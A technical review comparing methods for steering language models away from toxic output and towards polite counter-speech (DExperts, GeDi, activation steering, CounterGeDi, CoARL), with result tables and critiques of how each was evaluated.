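Liu and colleagues used 10,000 non-toxic openings from *RealToxicityPrompts* and generated 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each. GPT-2 Large was the base model. They tested PPLM on only 1,000 openings because it was so slow.

| System | Chance of at least one toxic output in 25 | Average maximum toxicity | Perplexity | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
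| GPT-2 Large alone | 0.520 | 0.527 | 25 | 0.09 |
| PPLM | 0.518 | 0.520 | 33 | 25.39 |
| GPT-2 with further training on clean web text | 0.360 | 0.428 | 31 | 0.09 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 0.363 | 60 | 0.28 |
| DExperts, small experts | 0.118 | 0.302 | 38 | 0.19 |
| DExperts, large experts | 0.128 | 0.314 | 32 | 0.33 |

The first measure is the share of openings for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or more on Perspective API. Average maximum toxicity is the highest score among the 25 continuations, averaged over all openings. Both measures depend entirely on Perspective, which sometimes wrongly scores harmless mentions of minorities as toxic.

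Perplexity is a rough measure of fluency. A larger model, here GPT-2 XL, reads the finished text and assigns a probability to each of its $T$ tokens:

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 25 means that the larger model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 25 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity usually means more fluent text, but dull or repetitive text also scores low, and a few garbled outputs can raise the average a lot.

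DExperts was the best at avoiding toxicity and had much lower perplexity than GeDi. Its small experts avoided toxicity as well as the large ones did, though with somewhat higher perplexity.

The figure of 0.520 makes GPT-2 sound more toxic than it is, because it reflects only the most toxic of 25 attempts. If the attempts are independent, at least 3 percent of GPT-2's individual outputs were toxic, compared with at least 0.5 percent for DExperts. This may be why human raters saw a smaller difference. When Liu and colleagues showed people pairs of single outputs for 120 openings, the raters picked DExperts as less toxic only 10 percentage points more often than they picked GPT-2, and they found the two equally fluent.

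Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with GPT-2 Small and one output per opening. About 4.2 percent of outputs scored as toxic without DExperts, and none did with it. When the openings came from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements that express prejudice without slurs, 1.5 percent of the DExperts outputs scored as toxic. The true share is probably higher, since toxicity classifiers are poor at recognising this kind of text. The comparison between the two sets of openings used DExperts for both, so it does not show how much the steering helped against implicit hate.

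Their version took 2.0 seconds per output, ten times as long as the plain model's 0.2 seconds. Liu and colleagues measured a slowdown of two to four times, which is closer to what would be expected from running three models instead of one, so the rest of the delay probably came from the implementation.

### Control against fluency

Stronger control generally makes the writing worse, because raising $\omega$ or $\alpha$ reduces the influence of the base model's prediction, which reflects grammar, topic and the preceding words. Liu and colleagues varied $\alpha$ and found that perplexity rose smoothly as toxicity fell. They chose an $\alpha$ of 2.0 for reducing toxicity. For controlling positive or negative tone they chose 3.2, beyond which raising $\alpha$ added little control.

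Steering too strongly can reduce control. In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) steered text towards a reading level by adding a fixed amount to the logits of suitable words. When they added 1.0, a language-model judge recognised the intended level in 65 percent of texts. This rose to 85 percent at 1.5 but fell at 2.0 and 2.5, apparently because the writing became so incoherent that its level was hard to recognise.

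It is less clear how much fluency GeDi loses. Krause and colleagues' human raters found its detoxified text at least as well written as plain GPT-2's, but Liu and colleagues measured a perplexity of 60 for GeDi against 25 for GPT-2. Krause and colleagues always took the most probable token, however, while Liu and colleagues sampled. Perplexity also penalises unusual wording that readers may not mind. An operator choosing a control strength would do better to read twenty drafts at each of several settings than to rely on perplexity.

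### What the methods need

GeDi and DExperts need the base model's next-token probabilities at every step, ideally for the whole vocabulary. The base model must also share a vocabulary with the models that steer it. If it splits "Norlander" into two tokens and an expert splits it into three, their predictions do not line up. Both methods also need text labelled for the attribute. DExperts can use the base model in place of the expert, so that it needs only examples of toxic text, but this raised the chance of a toxic output to 0.191 and perplexity to 52.

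PPLM and other methods that change a model's internal state need more, namely the model's weights on a computer that the user controls.

Companies that sell access to a model usually keep its weights private. Liu and colleagues could still steer Ada, a small version of GPT-3, because OpenAI's interface returned the 100 most probable tokens at each step. Steering among those 100 reduced the chance of a toxic output from 0.515 to 0.111, about the same as with GPT-2. If an interface returns only finished text, neither GeDi nor DExperts works. The user can still write instructions, or generate several replies and choose among them.

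### Later work on next-word probabilities

Researchers in 2025 and 2026 still use GeDi and DExperts, but mostly as baselines for newer methods. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, reran several methods on GPT-2 Large, using 1,199 openings especially likely to lead to toxic text. They generated three outputs per opening at a temperature of 0.1. The share of openings with at least one toxic output was 64 percent for the plain model, 56 percent with DExperts and 25 percent with GeDi. RAD, a 2023 method in which a trained reward model scores the candidate tokens, lowered this to 5 percent at its strongest setting.

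This reverses the earlier ranking of GeDi and DExperts, possibly because of the low temperature. Saglam and Kalogerias found that another method, SASA, had little effect at a temperature of 0.1 because nearly all the probability was already on one token. In the three-word example, applying a temperature of 0.1 before truncation would leave "stupid" as the only word DExperts could choose. So a control strength tuned at one temperature may be useless at another, and low temperatures are common in practice.

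Their own method, TIDE, makes small changes to the numbers that represent the prompt's words, rather than adjusting the next-word probabilities directly. It checks how toxic the resulting output is and repeats until the toxicity score drops below 0.5. With TIDE, only 0.3 percent of prompts led to a toxic output. That figure is biased in TIDE's favor because they used the same classifier to decide when to stop and to score the final output, although TIDE also did well when they scored its output with a different classifier. TIDE took up to 9 seconds per output, compared with about 1 for RAD.

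An and colleagues went in the direction of simplicity. Their method, SWAI, needs no second language model. It counts which words are typical of polite text and which of impolite text, then at each step adds 1.5 to the logits of the more typical half of the base model's 100 likeliest tokens. They tested it on online requests with three target classes: polite, neutral and impolite. With Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, GPT-4o judged that the output matched the target in these shares of cases:

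| Method | Matches the target | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 57% | 19 |
| GeDi | 22% | 52 |
| DExperts | 69% | 16 |
| SWAI | 77% | 26 |

DExperts produced the most fluent text here and had the second-best control. GeDi did worse than the one in three expected from guessing if the classes were balanced, so something probably went wrong in adapting it to Llama. The result for prompting is also weaker evidence against the method than it looks, because An and colleagues used versions of Llama that had not been trained to follow instructions, and such models often continue a prompt instead of obeying it.

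Steering can also be applied once, to clean training data, instead of every time a model writes. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, used a small model trained on toxic text as a kind of anti-expert while a larger model rewrote training data. Where the small model gave a token a much higher probability than the larger one did, the program lowered that token's logit. GPT-2 XL trained on the cleaned text had an 18 percent chance of producing something toxic in 25 attempts, down from 42 percent. Because the steering is done before training, the finished model runs at normal speed.

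### Steering internal activations

Most recent work on steering has moved back inside the model, where PPLM started. Activations are the numbers that a model computes at each layer while it processes text. In activation steering, a researcher typically runs the model on toxic and neutral texts, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a direction $v$ that roughly corresponds to toxicity. While the model writes, the program adds a multiple of that direction to the activations $h$:

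$$\tilde h = h + k\,v$$

A negative $k$ steers the model away from toxicity and a positive $k$ steers it towards toxicity. PPLM has to compute a new direction for every token, but here the researcher computes $v$ once and reuses it, so steering adds almost nothing to the running time.

Steering can greatly reduce toxicity. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) reports cutting it about eightfold in Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3 8B. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) reports up to 43 percent less toxicity than an earlier steering method, with no further loss of general ability. Both papers measured toxicity with an automatic classifier and a language-model judge.

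Here too, controlling the model can make its text less fluent. In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma 2 2B away from toxicity while it answered ordinary instructions. Adding the steering direction at every token raised perplexity from 23 to 41 and made the text more repetitive. They then steered only half the tokens, chosen by a controller that tracks how far the text has recently drifted from the target. Perplexity was then 24, and GPT-5 mini preferred the steered answers to the unsteered ones in 56 percent of comparisons. When they steered the model towards fear or sadness, steering about half the tokens achieved 89 to 92 percent of the effect of steering them all.

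*GAPS* (2026) also finds that selective steering gives lower perplexity at the same level of toxicity. Selective steering preserved general knowledge better on a Gemma model, though not on a smaller Qwen model from Alibaba. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) steers a larger Qwen model, with 27 billion parameters, towards compassion and honesty, and finds that the text still becomes less coherent as uniform steering gets stronger.

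Steering can also fail on individual texts even when it works on average. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested seven ways of building the prompts used to compute the steering direction. All seven worked on average, but the effect varied greatly between samples and was often the opposite of what was intended. This is a serious weakness in a tool that drafts public replies, because one reply that is ruder than intended can do harm even if the average reply is kinder.

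Politeness has received much less attention than toxicity. *From Black Box to Controller* (2026), which steers individual neurons, describes politeness steering as barely explored and had no earlier results for comparison.

### Whether steering still competes with a prompt

In 2020, GPT-2 could not reliably follow an instruction to be polite, so an operator needed a method like GeDi. Current models can follow such instructions, so prompting is now the standard for judging other methods. According to *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026), comparisons show that prompting remains a strong baseline and can balance control and quality better than activation steering. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trained a steering method to imitate a prompt's effect on the activations. This method compared well with prompting at introducing a concept or persona, but prompting was still better for complex instructions.

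A request for counter-speech usually has several parts, such as "Disagree with this post, ask its author a question, and don't insult anyone." A single steering direction for politeness covers at most one of these. The favourable results for steering also come mostly from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and in the toxicity tests these models mostly continued sentences rather than replying to anyone.

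Steering remains competitive in a narrower role. It lets an operator who runs an open model adjust the model's output in small steps, which is hard to do by rewording a prompt. It can also be combined with a prompt, so that the prompt sets out what the reply should do and mild steering away from toxic wording makes a lapse less likely. For this role, a newer method such as RAD or selective activation steering is probably better than GeDi, while DExperts is still reasonable if a few hundred examples of the unwanted text are available and the temperature is not too low.

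## CounterGeDi: adding politeness, lower toxicity and emotion to replies

In 2022 Saha and colleagues published CounterGeDi, a system that steers counter-speech with up to three GeDi controllers at once. They wanted counter-speakers to be able to set the tone partly because, in a pilot study, messages with a sentimental or casual tone drew 83 percent more responses. The models they used are now obsolete, but developers still have to work out how to control several attributes together.

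### How the system writes a reply

The base model is the medium-sized DialoGPT, which has 345 million parameters and learned from 147 million Reddit conversations. Saha and colleagues trained a separate copy on the hateful messages and replies in each of three datasets: CONAN, where NGO experts wrote the replies, and the Reddit and Gab sets, where crowd-workers did. Each controller is a GPT-2 model trained as a generative discriminator for one attribute. The system writes a reply in three steps:

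1. DialoGPT takes in the hateful post and writes ten tokens without any control, to give the controllers some text to work from.
2. DialoGPT then computes a probability for every possible next token, and each active controller estimates how likely the reply would be to have its attribute if that token came next.
3. The program multiplies these numbers together, draws a token, and returns to step 2.

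With $n$ controllers, the rule is

$$P_w(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c_1, \dots, c_n) \propto P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(c_i \mid x_{1:t})^{\omega_i}$$

where $c_i$ is the wanted class for attribute $i$ and $\omega_i$ is its control strength. This is GeDi's ordinary rule with one factor for each attribute. A single controller gets a strength of 1, and two get 0.5 each. With three, politeness and low toxicity get 0.3 each and the emotion gets 0.4. The strengths always add up to 1, so every added controller weakens the others.

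These strengths are far below the 30 that Krause and colleagues used for GeDi. Saha and colleagues say they kept GeDi's other settings, which would include length scaling. In the earlier three-word example, a strength of 1 would lower the probability of "stupid" as the twentieth token only from 50 to 48 percent. If they did keep those settings, most of the steering probably came from GeDi's filter, which removes low-ranking tokens.

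The controllers receive only the reply, not the hateful post, so a politeness controller cannot distinguish a courteous sentence that opposes the post from one that agrees with it. The control also starts so late that the uncontrolled opening would take up more than half of a reply of about 16 words, the average length of human replies in the Reddit and Gab sets. Saha, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), members of the same research group, later pointed out that the opening matters a lot. In *On Zero-Shot Counterspeech Generation by LLMs*, they got models to write particular types of reply by supplying the first few words, such as "Are you aware of" for a question.

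CounterGeDi also samples at a temperature of 1.2, which makes unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen, and heavily penalises repeated tokens. Saha and colleagues chose these settings for variety, but the settings probably explain some of the garbled sentences in the published examples.

### The six controllers and their data

None of the controllers learned from counter-speech. Saha and colleagues trained them on existing collections of text labelled for politeness, toxicity or emotion.

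| Attribute | Labelled text | Share of training text with the label | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 1.39 million posts in nine grades, with only the top grade counted as polite | 20% | 0.93 |
| Toxicity (steered away from) | Comments from a public Kaggle competition, 143,000 of them for training | 10% | 0.60 |
| Joy | 416,809 posts labelled by emotion | 34% | 0.96 |
| Sadness | Same posts | 29% | 0.98 |
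| Anger | Same posts | 14% | 0.96 |
| Fear | Same posts | 11% | 0.94 |

F1 combines the share of true cases that a classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are correct, and here it is averaged over the two classes. For each emotion, Saha and colleagues treated the other emotions as the unwanted class. They left out love and surprise, which each made up less than a tenth of the posts.

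The toxicity controller was clearly the weakest. It classified 85 percent of its test comments correctly, but a program that called every comment harmless would have scored 96 percent, because only 4 percent were toxic. Given one toxic and one harmless comment, the controller would rate the toxic one as more toxic about 84 percent of the time. That gave it some use, since GeDi's filter depends on ranking, but it was a poor basis for controlling toxicity, where an NGO would probably least tolerate mistakes.

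### Results with one control

Saha and colleagues generated five replies to each hateful message and scored them with separate classifiers. Politeness scores range from 0 to 7. The other scores are a classifier's average confidence, from 0 to 1, that the reply has the attribute. Each cell gives the score without a controller, then with the matching one.

| Attribute | CONAN | Reddit | Gab |
|---|---|---|---|
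| Politeness | 3.91 → 4.54 | 5.24 → 6.05 | 5.14 → 6.11 |
| Non-toxicity | 0.64 → 0.68 | 0.82 → 0.87 | 0.81 → 0.85 |
| Joy | 0.18 → 0.34 | 0.63 → 0.72 | 0.66 → 0.77 |
| Anger | 0.09 → 0.11 | 0.17 → 0.27 | 0.17 → 0.26 |
| Sadness | 0.04 → 0.08 | 0.06 → 0.10 | 0.05 → 0.10 |
| Fear | 0.01 → 0.05 | 0.00 → 0.02 | 0.00 → 0.02 |

Every score moved in the intended direction, though some gains look larger as percentages. Joy on CONAN rose by nearly 90 percent because it started at only 0.18, and sadness doubled to just 0.08. The politeness gains are more convincing, at 0.6 to 1 point on all three datasets. Non-toxicity rose by only 0.04 or 0.05.

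The joy scores look odd even without control. A model trained on crowd-workers' replies to Reddit posts scored 0.63 for joy, though many of those replies ask people to stop using a slur. The emotion classifier had labels for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and neutral text, but none for gratitude or courtesy, so it may well have classed a reply ending in "thank you" as joyful.

### The Generate, Prune, Select baseline

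Saha and colleagues compared their system with Generate, Prune, Select (GPS), a 2021 method that doesn't use steering. GPS first builds a pool of tens of thousands of replies, some taken from the training data and the rest generated by a small neural network. It then discards the ungrammatical ones and chooses the reply that best matches the hateful post.

On CONAN, GPS scored 41.5 for BLEU-2, a measure of the words and word pairs that a generated reply shares with human ones, while DialoGPT scored 12.7. But the GPS replies had a novelty score of only 0.18, compared with 0.84 for DialoGPT. A score of 0.18 means the average reply overlapped by about 82 percent with the most similar sentence in the training data. Most of the test replies probably also appear in the training data, so GPS could get a high BLEU-2 score by retrieving them.

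The GPS results also raise doubts about the politeness classifier. On Reddit, GPS replies scored 1.62 out of 7 and uncontrolled DialoGPT replies scored 5.24, even though the GPS replies were close to the sentences DialoGPT had learned from. Human raters also found DialoGPT more polite, but by a much smaller margin, at 2.66 against 1.83 out of 5. The classifier may have been reacting partly to something other than tone, such as length or a closing "thank you".

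### Why joy helps politeness and anger does not

Joy, politeness and low toxicity worked well together when Saha and colleagues combined three controllers. On CONAN, non-toxicity reached 0.74 and joy 0.49, both higher than with only the controller for that attribute. Politeness was 4.13, below the 4.54 it reached with its own controller alone but above the 3.91 without any controller. The pattern was the same on Reddit and Gab.

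As an invented example, suppose the ten free tokens in a reply to the Norland post are "That is not true of people from Norland." The next word could be "Thanks", leading to a courteous ending, "Most", leading to a fact about Norlanders, or "Idiot", leading to an insult. The table leaves out length scaling and filtering.

| Next word | Base model | Polite | Non-toxic | Joyful | Angry | Result with joy, politeness, low toxicity | Result with anger, politeness, low toxicity |
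|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thanks | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Most | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| Idiot | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.07 | 0.22 |

The polite, non-toxic and joyful controllers all make "Thanks" more likely and "Idiot" less likely, so their effects add up even though each has less than half of the total strength. Replacing joy with anger cancels much of this effect. "Idiot" falls only to 0.22, and "Thanks" is slightly less likely than without control. Neither combination makes "Most", the only option that begins an argument, much more likely.

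Saha and colleagues' results fit this explanation. With anger as the third control, politeness on CONAN dropped to 3.06, well below its level without any control, and the anger score was 0.08, slightly lower than the uncontrolled model's 0.09. On Reddit and Gab, the anger score rose only slightly above its uncontrolled level, and politeness fell by about a point.

CounterGeDi also tests each combination of three controllers with one removed at a time. The attributes overlapped, and the joy score partly measures politeness. With only politeness and low toxicity controlled, joy scored 0.37 on CONAN, compared with 0.34 with the joy controller alone. It was also higher on Reddit (0.76 against 0.72) and Gab (0.82 against 0.77).

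Removing the politeness controller from combinations of controllers lowered politeness by an average of 12 to 15 percent, depending on the dataset. Removing the toxicity controller changed non-toxicity by only 1 or 2 percent. On CONAN, the joy and politeness controllers together gave a non-toxicity score of 0.73, higher than the toxicity controller did alone. A builder could therefore have left the toxicity controller out of these combinations with almost no effect on the scores.

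The published politeness scores for sadness and fear appear to contain a copying error. With three controls, the Reddit scores of 3.56 and 4.00 are identical to those for CONAN.

### What human raters saw

Saha and colleagues also asked five students to compare replies. For each attribute and dataset, the students saw 20 sets of three replies: one from GPS, one from plain DialoGPT and one from DialoGPT steered towards that attribute. Two students rated each set on a scale from 0 to 5, without knowing which system had produced which reply. The table gives the ratings for plain DialoGPT, then for steered DialoGPT, and leaves out GPS.

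| Attribute | CONAN | Reddit | Gab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 0.59 → 2.00 | 2.66 → 3.50 | 2.17 → 3.21 |
| Joy | 2.50 → 1.00 | 2.50 → 3.33 | 2.50 → 2.92 |
| Anger | 3.00 → 4.00 | 1.50 → 2.00 | 1.66 → 1.90 |
| Sadness | 0.75 → 1.00 | 0.66 → 2.00 | 1.11 → 2.03 |
| Fear | 0.75 → 2.00 | 1.33 → 1.25 | 0.89 → 1.00 |

The human ratings rose in 13 of the 15 comparisons, which is decent evidence that readers could notice the steering. Politeness again improved most consistently. But on CONAN, the human rating for joy fell from 2.50 to 1.00 while the classifier's joy score nearly doubled, the sharpest disagreement between people and the classifier.

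The sample is small, and some averages probably rest on only a handful of ratings rather than 40. An average of 40 ratings would be a multiple of 0.025, so it could not round to 0.59, 0.66 or 2.66. Including GPS, 13 of the 15 averages on CONAN are also exact multiples of 0.25, which would be unlikely if each came from 40 ratings. Having so few ratings makes both the gain in politeness on CONAN and the fall in joy less certain.

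Saha and colleagues did not ask the students to rate toxicity because the steered and unsteered replies had such similar toxicity scores. This was a sensible way to save the students' time, but the claim of lower toxicity therefore depends entirely on a change of 0.04 or 0.05 in a classifier's scores. They also did not ask the students whether the replies were relevant, persuasive or fit to post.

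*Validating Automatic Evaluation of Controllable Counterspeech Generation* (Zheng, Ross and Magdy, 2026) lists CounterGeDi among the systems evaluated with classifiers whose accuracy the developers did not report. Even good accuracy might not have made those evaluations reliable. Zheng and colleagues trained an empathy classifier that did as well as the average human annotator on test replies, but it did not reliably rank six language models in the same order as two experts did.

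### Whether the replies still answered the post

Saha and colleagues conclude that control did not make the replies less relevant, because BLEU-2 hardly changed. On CONAN, it was 12.7 without control and ranged from 11.6 to 13.8 with a single control. On Reddit and Gab, it rose slightly with a single control. Fluency, scored by a grammar classifier, mostly rose or fell by a few hundredths. The largest drop on CONAN was from 0.78 to 0.72.

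BLEU-2 is a weak measure of relevance. A reply scores higher when it shares words with human replies, and many of the crowd-workers' replies are stock requests for better language. A reply made of such phrases can score well whatever the post was about. This may explain the small rise in scores on Reddit and Gab, since steering towards politeness produces more of these phrases.

The published examples include replies that don't fit their posts, a problem the score can miss. The "mwahaha" reply quoted earlier hardly answers its post. A "joy" reply to an antisemitic post objects to language about Muslims and thanks the author for using better language in future. A third post describes the kidnapping and torture of a disabled person, and one of the replies condemns racism and explains human genetic variation.

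The emotion controls often worked by naming the emotion. Two of the three examples controlled only for sadness contain the word "sad", and the one example controlled for fear contains "afraid" and "fear". Replies with such words can easily score well on an emotion classifier, but the words do little to help the people attacked.

Some of these failures would probably have occurred without steering, because DialoGPT was not very good at the task. Most of the published examples don't include an uncontrolled version of the same reply, so readers can't compare the two to see how much damage the controllers did.

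### Later work

CounterGeDi seems to have no published replication, and later researchers have mostly cited it without running it. *Outcome-Constrained Large Language Models for Countering Hate Speech* lists it in a table of earlier systems. Saha, Agrawal and colleagues describe it as the only previous work to use generative discriminators for particular types of counter-speech, but compare GPT-2, DialoGPT, FlanT5 and ChatGPT instead. Zheng and colleagues compare 15 prompted models. It is therefore unclear how CounterGeDi would compare with a current model given a one-sentence instruction, though its replies would very likely be less fluent and relevant.

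In a 2024 study, Saha, Agrawal and colleagues also corrected two weaknesses of the earlier evaluation. They kept the hateful test messages out of the training data and dropped BLEU because it is unsuited to judging single sentences. ChatGPT, with no training on counter-speech pairs, did much better than the other models on most measures, although its replies were harder to read.

The closest successor is HiPPrO, which Kumar, Bandhakavi and Chakraborty (2025) designed to control a reply's strategy and emotion together (*Counterspeech the ultimate shield! Multi-Conditioned Counterspeech Generation through Attributed Prefix Learning*). It uses prefixes, small sets of trainable numbers added to each layer of a model while the model itself stays unchanged. They trained one prefix for the strategy, froze it, and trained a second for the emotion on top. Finally, they trained the system to favour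 the human reply over its own. Their comparison included GPS and DialoGPT but not CounterGeDi.

HiPPrO improves on CounterGeDi mainly through its data. Five annotators labelled 13,973 replies from IntentCONANv2 for emotion, so the "joy" label describes joy as it appears in counter-speech. In these labels, emotion depends closely on strategy. About 72 percent of the positive replies were labelled joyful, compared with 3 percent of the questions, and 44 percent of the questions were labelled angry. A model trained on these replies therefore has few examples of joyful questions to learn from, and an emotion control that ignores strategy may produce a joyful reply that isn't a question.

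A classifier found the requested strategy in 93 percent of HiPPrO's replies and the requested emotion in 71 percent. For GPT-4, prompted without examples, the figures were 55 and 79 percent. The classifier was right about emotion only about three times in four, so the difference between 71 and 79 percent may not mean much. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their measures do not fully match how people judge counter-speech.

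### What a builder could still use

CounterGeDi's most useful feature is its separate controls. The counter-speaker chooses the attributes, and a builder can add a new one by training another small model, without retraining the base model or the existing controllers. Saha and colleagues also measured every controlled attribute for each combination, a practice worth copying. If they had reported only the anger score for the anger combination, readers would not have known that politeness fell below its uncontrolled level.

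CounterGeDi's models are not worth reusing, because current models write far better replies than DialoGPT and can follow a request for politeness directly. The GPT-2 controllers also only work with a model that shares their vocabulary, as DialoGPT does, which rules out most newer models. Anyone rebuilding the system on an open model should give the controllers the hateful post as well as the reply, train them on labelled counter-speech, and apply control from the first word if it is meant to affect strategy.

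Many users would find it simpler to choose among finished drafts. GPS relied on selection, and *Assessing the Human Likeness of AI-Generated Counterspeech* (2024) describes a later version in which a large language model writes several replies and classifiers pick the most diverse and relevant one. A counter-speaker could make that choice instead, perhaps with attribute scores beside each draft. The choice should not depend only on a joy score like the one used for CounterGeDi, because a draft that thanks the author of the Norland post could score higher than one that disagrees with the post.

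## Training and prompting current models to write counter-speech

Developers who want a polite reply now usually train the model further or change its input, and they rarely adjust next-word probabilities. None of the five main methods needs those probabilities, which GeDi and DExperts depend on.

| Route | What the builder does | Access needed | Control over tone | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
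| Supervised tuning | Trains the model on pairs of hateful message and reply | Weights, or a company's tuning service | Strong, but only towards the tone of the examples | Short or stock replies in the style of the data |
| Small add-ons (prefixes, LoRA) | Freezes the model and trains a few extra numbers, with a separate set for each strategy if needed | Weights | Strong where examples are plentiful | The same, and weak on rare combinations |
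| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | Scores the model's own replies automatically and trains it towards higher scores | Weights and more computing power | Firm for whatever the scores capture | Replies that score well without being good |
| Prompting with a named strategy | Describes the strategy in words, often with examples | A text interface | Good for politeness, patchy for humour | Bland replies that avoid the argument |
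| Retrieval | Looks up facts or similar cases and adds them to the prompt | A text interface and a search tool | Little by itself | Irrelevant or wrong evidence |

### Tuning on example replies

Supervised tuning adjusts the model's weights to make each human reply more probable, token by token, given the hateful message. The model learns the tone from the examples, so nobody has to describe it. This suits an NGO that has thousands of replies in its own voice, but few NGOs have that many. Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity describe the available datasets as often small, fragmented and culturally uneven.

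Retraining every weight is expensive, so many builders train a small add-on instead. HiPPrO's prefixes are one kind. Another is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix $W$ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, usually multiplied by a constant that is left out here:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the rank is 16, $B$ is 4,096 by 16 and $A$ is 16 by 4,096. The builder then trains 131,072 numbers, about 0.8 percent of the 16.8 million in $W$. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the unaltered model. An operator could keep one add-on for questions and another for denunciations, and swap them on the same base model.

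Tuning can control a smaller model's choice of strategy better than examples in a prompt. *Counter with Evidence!* (Nath, Kumar and Chakraborty, 2026) matched each of five kinds of hate with its own style of reply. A system succeeded only if it recognised the kind of hate and a classifier found the matching style in its reply. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 22 percent of messages without examples, 32 percent with five examples in the prompt, and 62 percent after LoRA tuning. The tuned model had the advantage of 3,912 training examples that showed which style went with which kind of hate. The model doesn't have to choose a strategy if an operator names one in the prompt.

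### Training on a reward

Tuning on pairs teaches a model to imitate the human replies, including the poor ones. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, each reply is scored, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. When another model provides the scores instead of people, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

Hengle and colleagues used it in 2024 for CoARL, a system that writes replies with a chosen intent. They trained it in three phases:

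1. They taught FLAN-T5, a Google model, to explain offensive statements in seven respects, including the group attacked, the speaker's intent and the likely emotional reaction.
2. They froze that model and trained a LoRA add-on on IntentCONANv2. The instruction named one of that dataset's four intents.
3. They had the model write replies, scored them with three classifiers, and trained it towards higher scores.

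The reward in the third phase is the average of three parts:

$$r = \frac{1}{3}\left[\frac{1 - S}{2} + Q + (1 - T)\right]$$

$S$ is the reply's stance, from −1 (opposes the post) to 1 (supports it). $Q$ is the quality of its argument and $T$ is its toxicity, both from 0 to 1. The scores below are invented.

| Reply to the Norland post | $S$ | $Q$ | $T$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Most Norlanders here have jobs. The council publishes the figures." | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.89 |
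| "Everyone deserves respect, and hate only divides us." | −0.4 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| "Only an idiot would write that about Norlanders." | −0.6 | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

This reward strongly discourages the insult but does much less to favor the factual reply over the bland one, which would fit under almost any hateful post.

As with PPLM, chasing a score can produce odd text, so Hengle and colleagues subtracted a penalty for moving away from the model they had at the end of the second phase:

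$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi_{RL}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{SFT}(y \mid x)}\, r(x,y)\right] - \epsilon\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{SFT} \,\|\, \pi_{RL}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the instruction with the hateful message, $y$ is a reply, and $\pi_{SFT}$ and $\pi_{RL}$ are the probabilities the model gives to replies before and after the third phase. The KL term grows as the two sets of probabilities diverge, and $\epsilon$ sets its weight.

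| System | Intent matched | Stance | Argument quality | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT, tuned | 0.921 | −0.118 | 0.811 | 0.106 |
| CoARL before reinforcement learning | 0.946 | −0.112 | 0.815 | 0.101 |
| CoARL | 0.944 | −0.130 | 0.824 | 0.067 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) with examples | 0.891 | −0.045 | 0.914 | 0.043 |

On these automatic scores, reinforcement learning cut toxicity by a third and barely changed the other measures. When Hengle and colleagues left toxicity out of the reward, toxicity stayed at 0.107. Without any training for the task, ChatGPT argued better and was less toxic, but it matched the intent less often and opposed the posts less clearly.

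Human judges saw a bigger difference. A panel of 35 people from language technology and social science judged CoARL's arguments more effective than those of its version without reinforcement learning in 81 percent of comparisons, and more effective than ChatGPT's in 62 percent. The study has no usable comparison with GPT-4, because the published GPT-4 scores are identical to those for GPT-3.5, probably through a copying error.

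### Giving the model the conversation

CoARL writes its reply from the hateful message alone. In July 2026, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues tested whether more context helps, in *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*. They had a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model, reply to 128 toxic comments from political forums on Reddit. They tried 36 set-ups that combined two kinds of change. One kind added information to the prompt, such as up to two earlier messages from the thread or ten older comments by the same user. The other tuned the model on 500 pairs from Multi-target CONAN, on 2,974 crowd-worker replies, or on several thousand ordinary exchanges from the political forums.

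On Mechanical Turk, 4,797 people rated 140 replies from seven of the set-ups. About half the raters saw only the comment and the reply, and the rest also saw the context. Raters who didn't see the context rated the untuned model given both the thread and the user's history higher than the plain untuned model on suitability and on its perceived chance of persuading the comment's author. Among raters who saw the context, giving the untuned model only the thread improved its perceived chance of persuading the author. All four tuned set-ups were rated worse than the plain untuned model on everything except sounding human.

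These ratings are guesses about persuasion by third parties who barely agreed with one another, and an earlier field experiment found that contextualised replies could increase toxicity. But the damage from tuning is also visible in the replies themselves:

| Set-up | Toxic | Very short, cut off or copied | No sign of moderation | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, comment only | 0% | 0.8% | 0% | 56 |
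| Untuned, with thread and history | 0% | 0.8% | 0% | 74 |
| Tuned on CONAN pairs and forum talk, comment only | 13.3% | 26.6% | 80.5% | 19 |
| Same tuning, with thread and history | 8.6% | 40.6% | 90.6% | 17 |

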